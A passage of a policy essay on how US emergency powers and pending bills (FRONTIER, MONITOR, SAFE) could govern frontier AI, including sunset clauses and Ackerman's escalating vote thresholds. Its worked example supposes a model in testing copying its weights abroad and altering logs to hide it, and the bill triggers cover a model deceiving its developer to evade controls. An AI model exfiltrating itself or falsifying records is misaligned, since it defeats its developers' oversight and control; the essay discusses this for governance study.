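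A similar AI law could bar the release of the largest models after a set date unless the regulator had published standards for them. In Europe, late standards instead became a reason to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. But Congress could always move the deadline, and a company facing a ban would lobby hard for that. A regulator that wanted a ban could also get one by not publishing standards.

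### Powers that expire

Several reformers have tried to keep the speed of emergency powers while making them harder to abuse. The simplest method is a sunset clause. The Cato Institute wants new declarations to expire after about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and to need another vote for each yearly renewal. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have set the limit at 30 days. It cleared House and Senate committees in December 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it when Schmidt wrote *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

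Under the 1976 Act, an emergency continues if Congress deadlocks, whereas with a sunset clause it would end. That is a clear improvement when the emergency was declared to build a border wall. It is less clearly one when the emergency was used to shut down a dangerous AI model, because the shutdown would end if Congress deadlocked.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the 11 September attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two at most. The legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months by a simple majority vote, for two more months by 60%, for another two by 70%, and after that only by 80% each time. Ackerman wanted governments to be able to reassure a frightened public without keeping the extra powers after the fear had passed. South Africa's constitution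 has a milder version, which requires 60% for every extension after the first.

Legislators can also define in advance what counts as an emergency. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, defined a "critical safety incident". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the term covered theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four require no harm, but that the government could still act only on large events.

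The Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, adds in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that the shutdown procedure should be tested before it is needed. Otherwise, a company might discover during a crisis that its hospital customers have no backup.

### One incident, worked through

Suppose that by March 2027 Congress has passed a law combining the July FRONTIER triggers with Ackerman's timetable. That month, engineers at an American AI company find that a model in internal testing has copied its weights to rented servers abroad and altered the logs to hide this, though nobody has been hurt.

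The company has to report the incident immediately. An official at the Commerce Department checks it against the list, where it fits at least two of the definitions, loss of control and deception of the developer. The official orders the company to stop running the model, including internally, and to preserve the evidence. The order can't recall the copy on the foreign servers. The president might reasonably use IEEPA to cut off payments to the company hosting that copy, since this part of the danger is abroad.

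If the company objects, a judge has to decide whether the weights left its servers and whether the logs are false, which are questions of fact. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, judges were fairly good at checking officials' claims against the record but very reluctant to second-guess forecasts about future models. Fixing the triggers in advance leaves judges far fewer forecasts to review.

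Then Congress has to vote. The table uses the most optimistic count of the midterm results for the Democrats, 56 senators and 261 representatives, and assumes that all of them vote to extend the order.

| Day the order would lapse | Vote needed for two more months | Republican senators needed | Republican representatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Simple majority | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | 60% | 4 | 0 |
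| 127 | 70% | 14 | 44 |
| 187 and every two months after | 80% | 24 | 87 |

The scheme works well if investigators find by the end of April that someone had given the model the wrong permissions, because the company then fixes the error and the order ends early. One party can keep the order going for 67 days, after which it needs the other's help. Under the 1976 Act, by contrast, a president could keep an emergency running for years unless 67 senators and 290 representatives voted to override a veto.

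The case is harder if investigators find the same behaviour in three other companies' models and have no fix. The danger would then last, and by September the votes of 21 senators would be enough to end the order. An industry that spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms might well find 21 willing to do so. Ackerman's design relies on Congress replacing the emergency with a normal law before the thresholds get that high. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so from day 127 passing one would take fewer votes than renewing the order, provided the president signed it.

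The scheme would be safer when applied to AI if the company had to show an independent tester that it had fixed the fault before restarting its model. The government's emergency power could then lapse on Ackerman's timetable without the model restarting automatically. Airlines have to do something similar before they return a grounded aircraft to service.

### Three bills in Congress

Nothing like that scheme is before Congress, but by early December 2026 there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

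| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Before release, a developer must | Meet no binding federal safety standard | Get the government's approval | Meet government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
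| What the government can block | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without a licence | Models the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had released an outline on 19 November in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor and the only one that deals with AI systems improving themselves. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This comes close to the pause Sanders wants, but an official would decide case by case.

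The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the U.S. House of Representatives, required a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Even catastrophic risks were therefore weighed against benefits rather than given absolute priority. The July text also allowed emergency orders to suspend models, including those a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

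The bills would take effect slowly. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months, which means September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days for each of three main sets of rules, including those for licensing independent testers. MONITOR's licences also depend on independent testers, so that bill would be hard to carry out until there were enough of them.

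SAFE sensibly starts with the halting power, which is most useful while the other protections are missing. But that power is also the closest to emergency rule, and for 18 months officials would use it without most of the standards meant to guide it. Writing the July FRONTIER triggers into SAFE would partly fix this.

A company that disagreed with a blocking order could normally go to a federal court, which would ask whether the regulator had exceeded its legal powers or acted arbitrarily. The testers also need oversight. FRONTIER's July version required the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, to report every year on whether the testers remained independent of the AI industry. SAFE avoids that problem by using government evaluators, but the government then has to recruit them. Kornbluh contrasts the current testing centre's small budget with the $2.1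 billion a year that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The executive has moved much faster than Congress. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). By 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Most of SAFE's protections would take a year and a half to put in place, while the Force gave companies a few weeks.

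Congress has passed no law requiring these audits. Developers will probably comply anyway, because the administration has shown it can hurt them without one. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model, then limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees this as the start of government approval for frontier models, because a wider release came only after the administration gave a "green light" in July. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as, in effect, a way to put this practice into law.

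Under Executive Order 14409, the government's official review of AI models before release is voluntary. In August five Democratic senators criticised the standards behind it as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days on what public process and standards the administration used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. They also argued that clear standards would strengthen national security, because companies and their customers would know the rules while the government could still act quickly.

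Informal pressure from the president needs no emergency declaration, so the limits on declarations don't apply to it. It has no sunset, Congress doesn't have to renew it, and when a company complies to stay on good terms with the White House, judges have nothing to review. Frazier's worry about emergency powers is fair, but informal pressure may be an easier way for a president to control AI without a vote.

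The Force may still do some good. External audits before the new year are better than none, and Trump was dismissing the danger only weeks before he created the Force. But Trump or a successor could drop the requirement as quickly as the Force imposed it. An auditor who may lose the client a month later has less reason to be strict than one who knows the law will require another audit next year.
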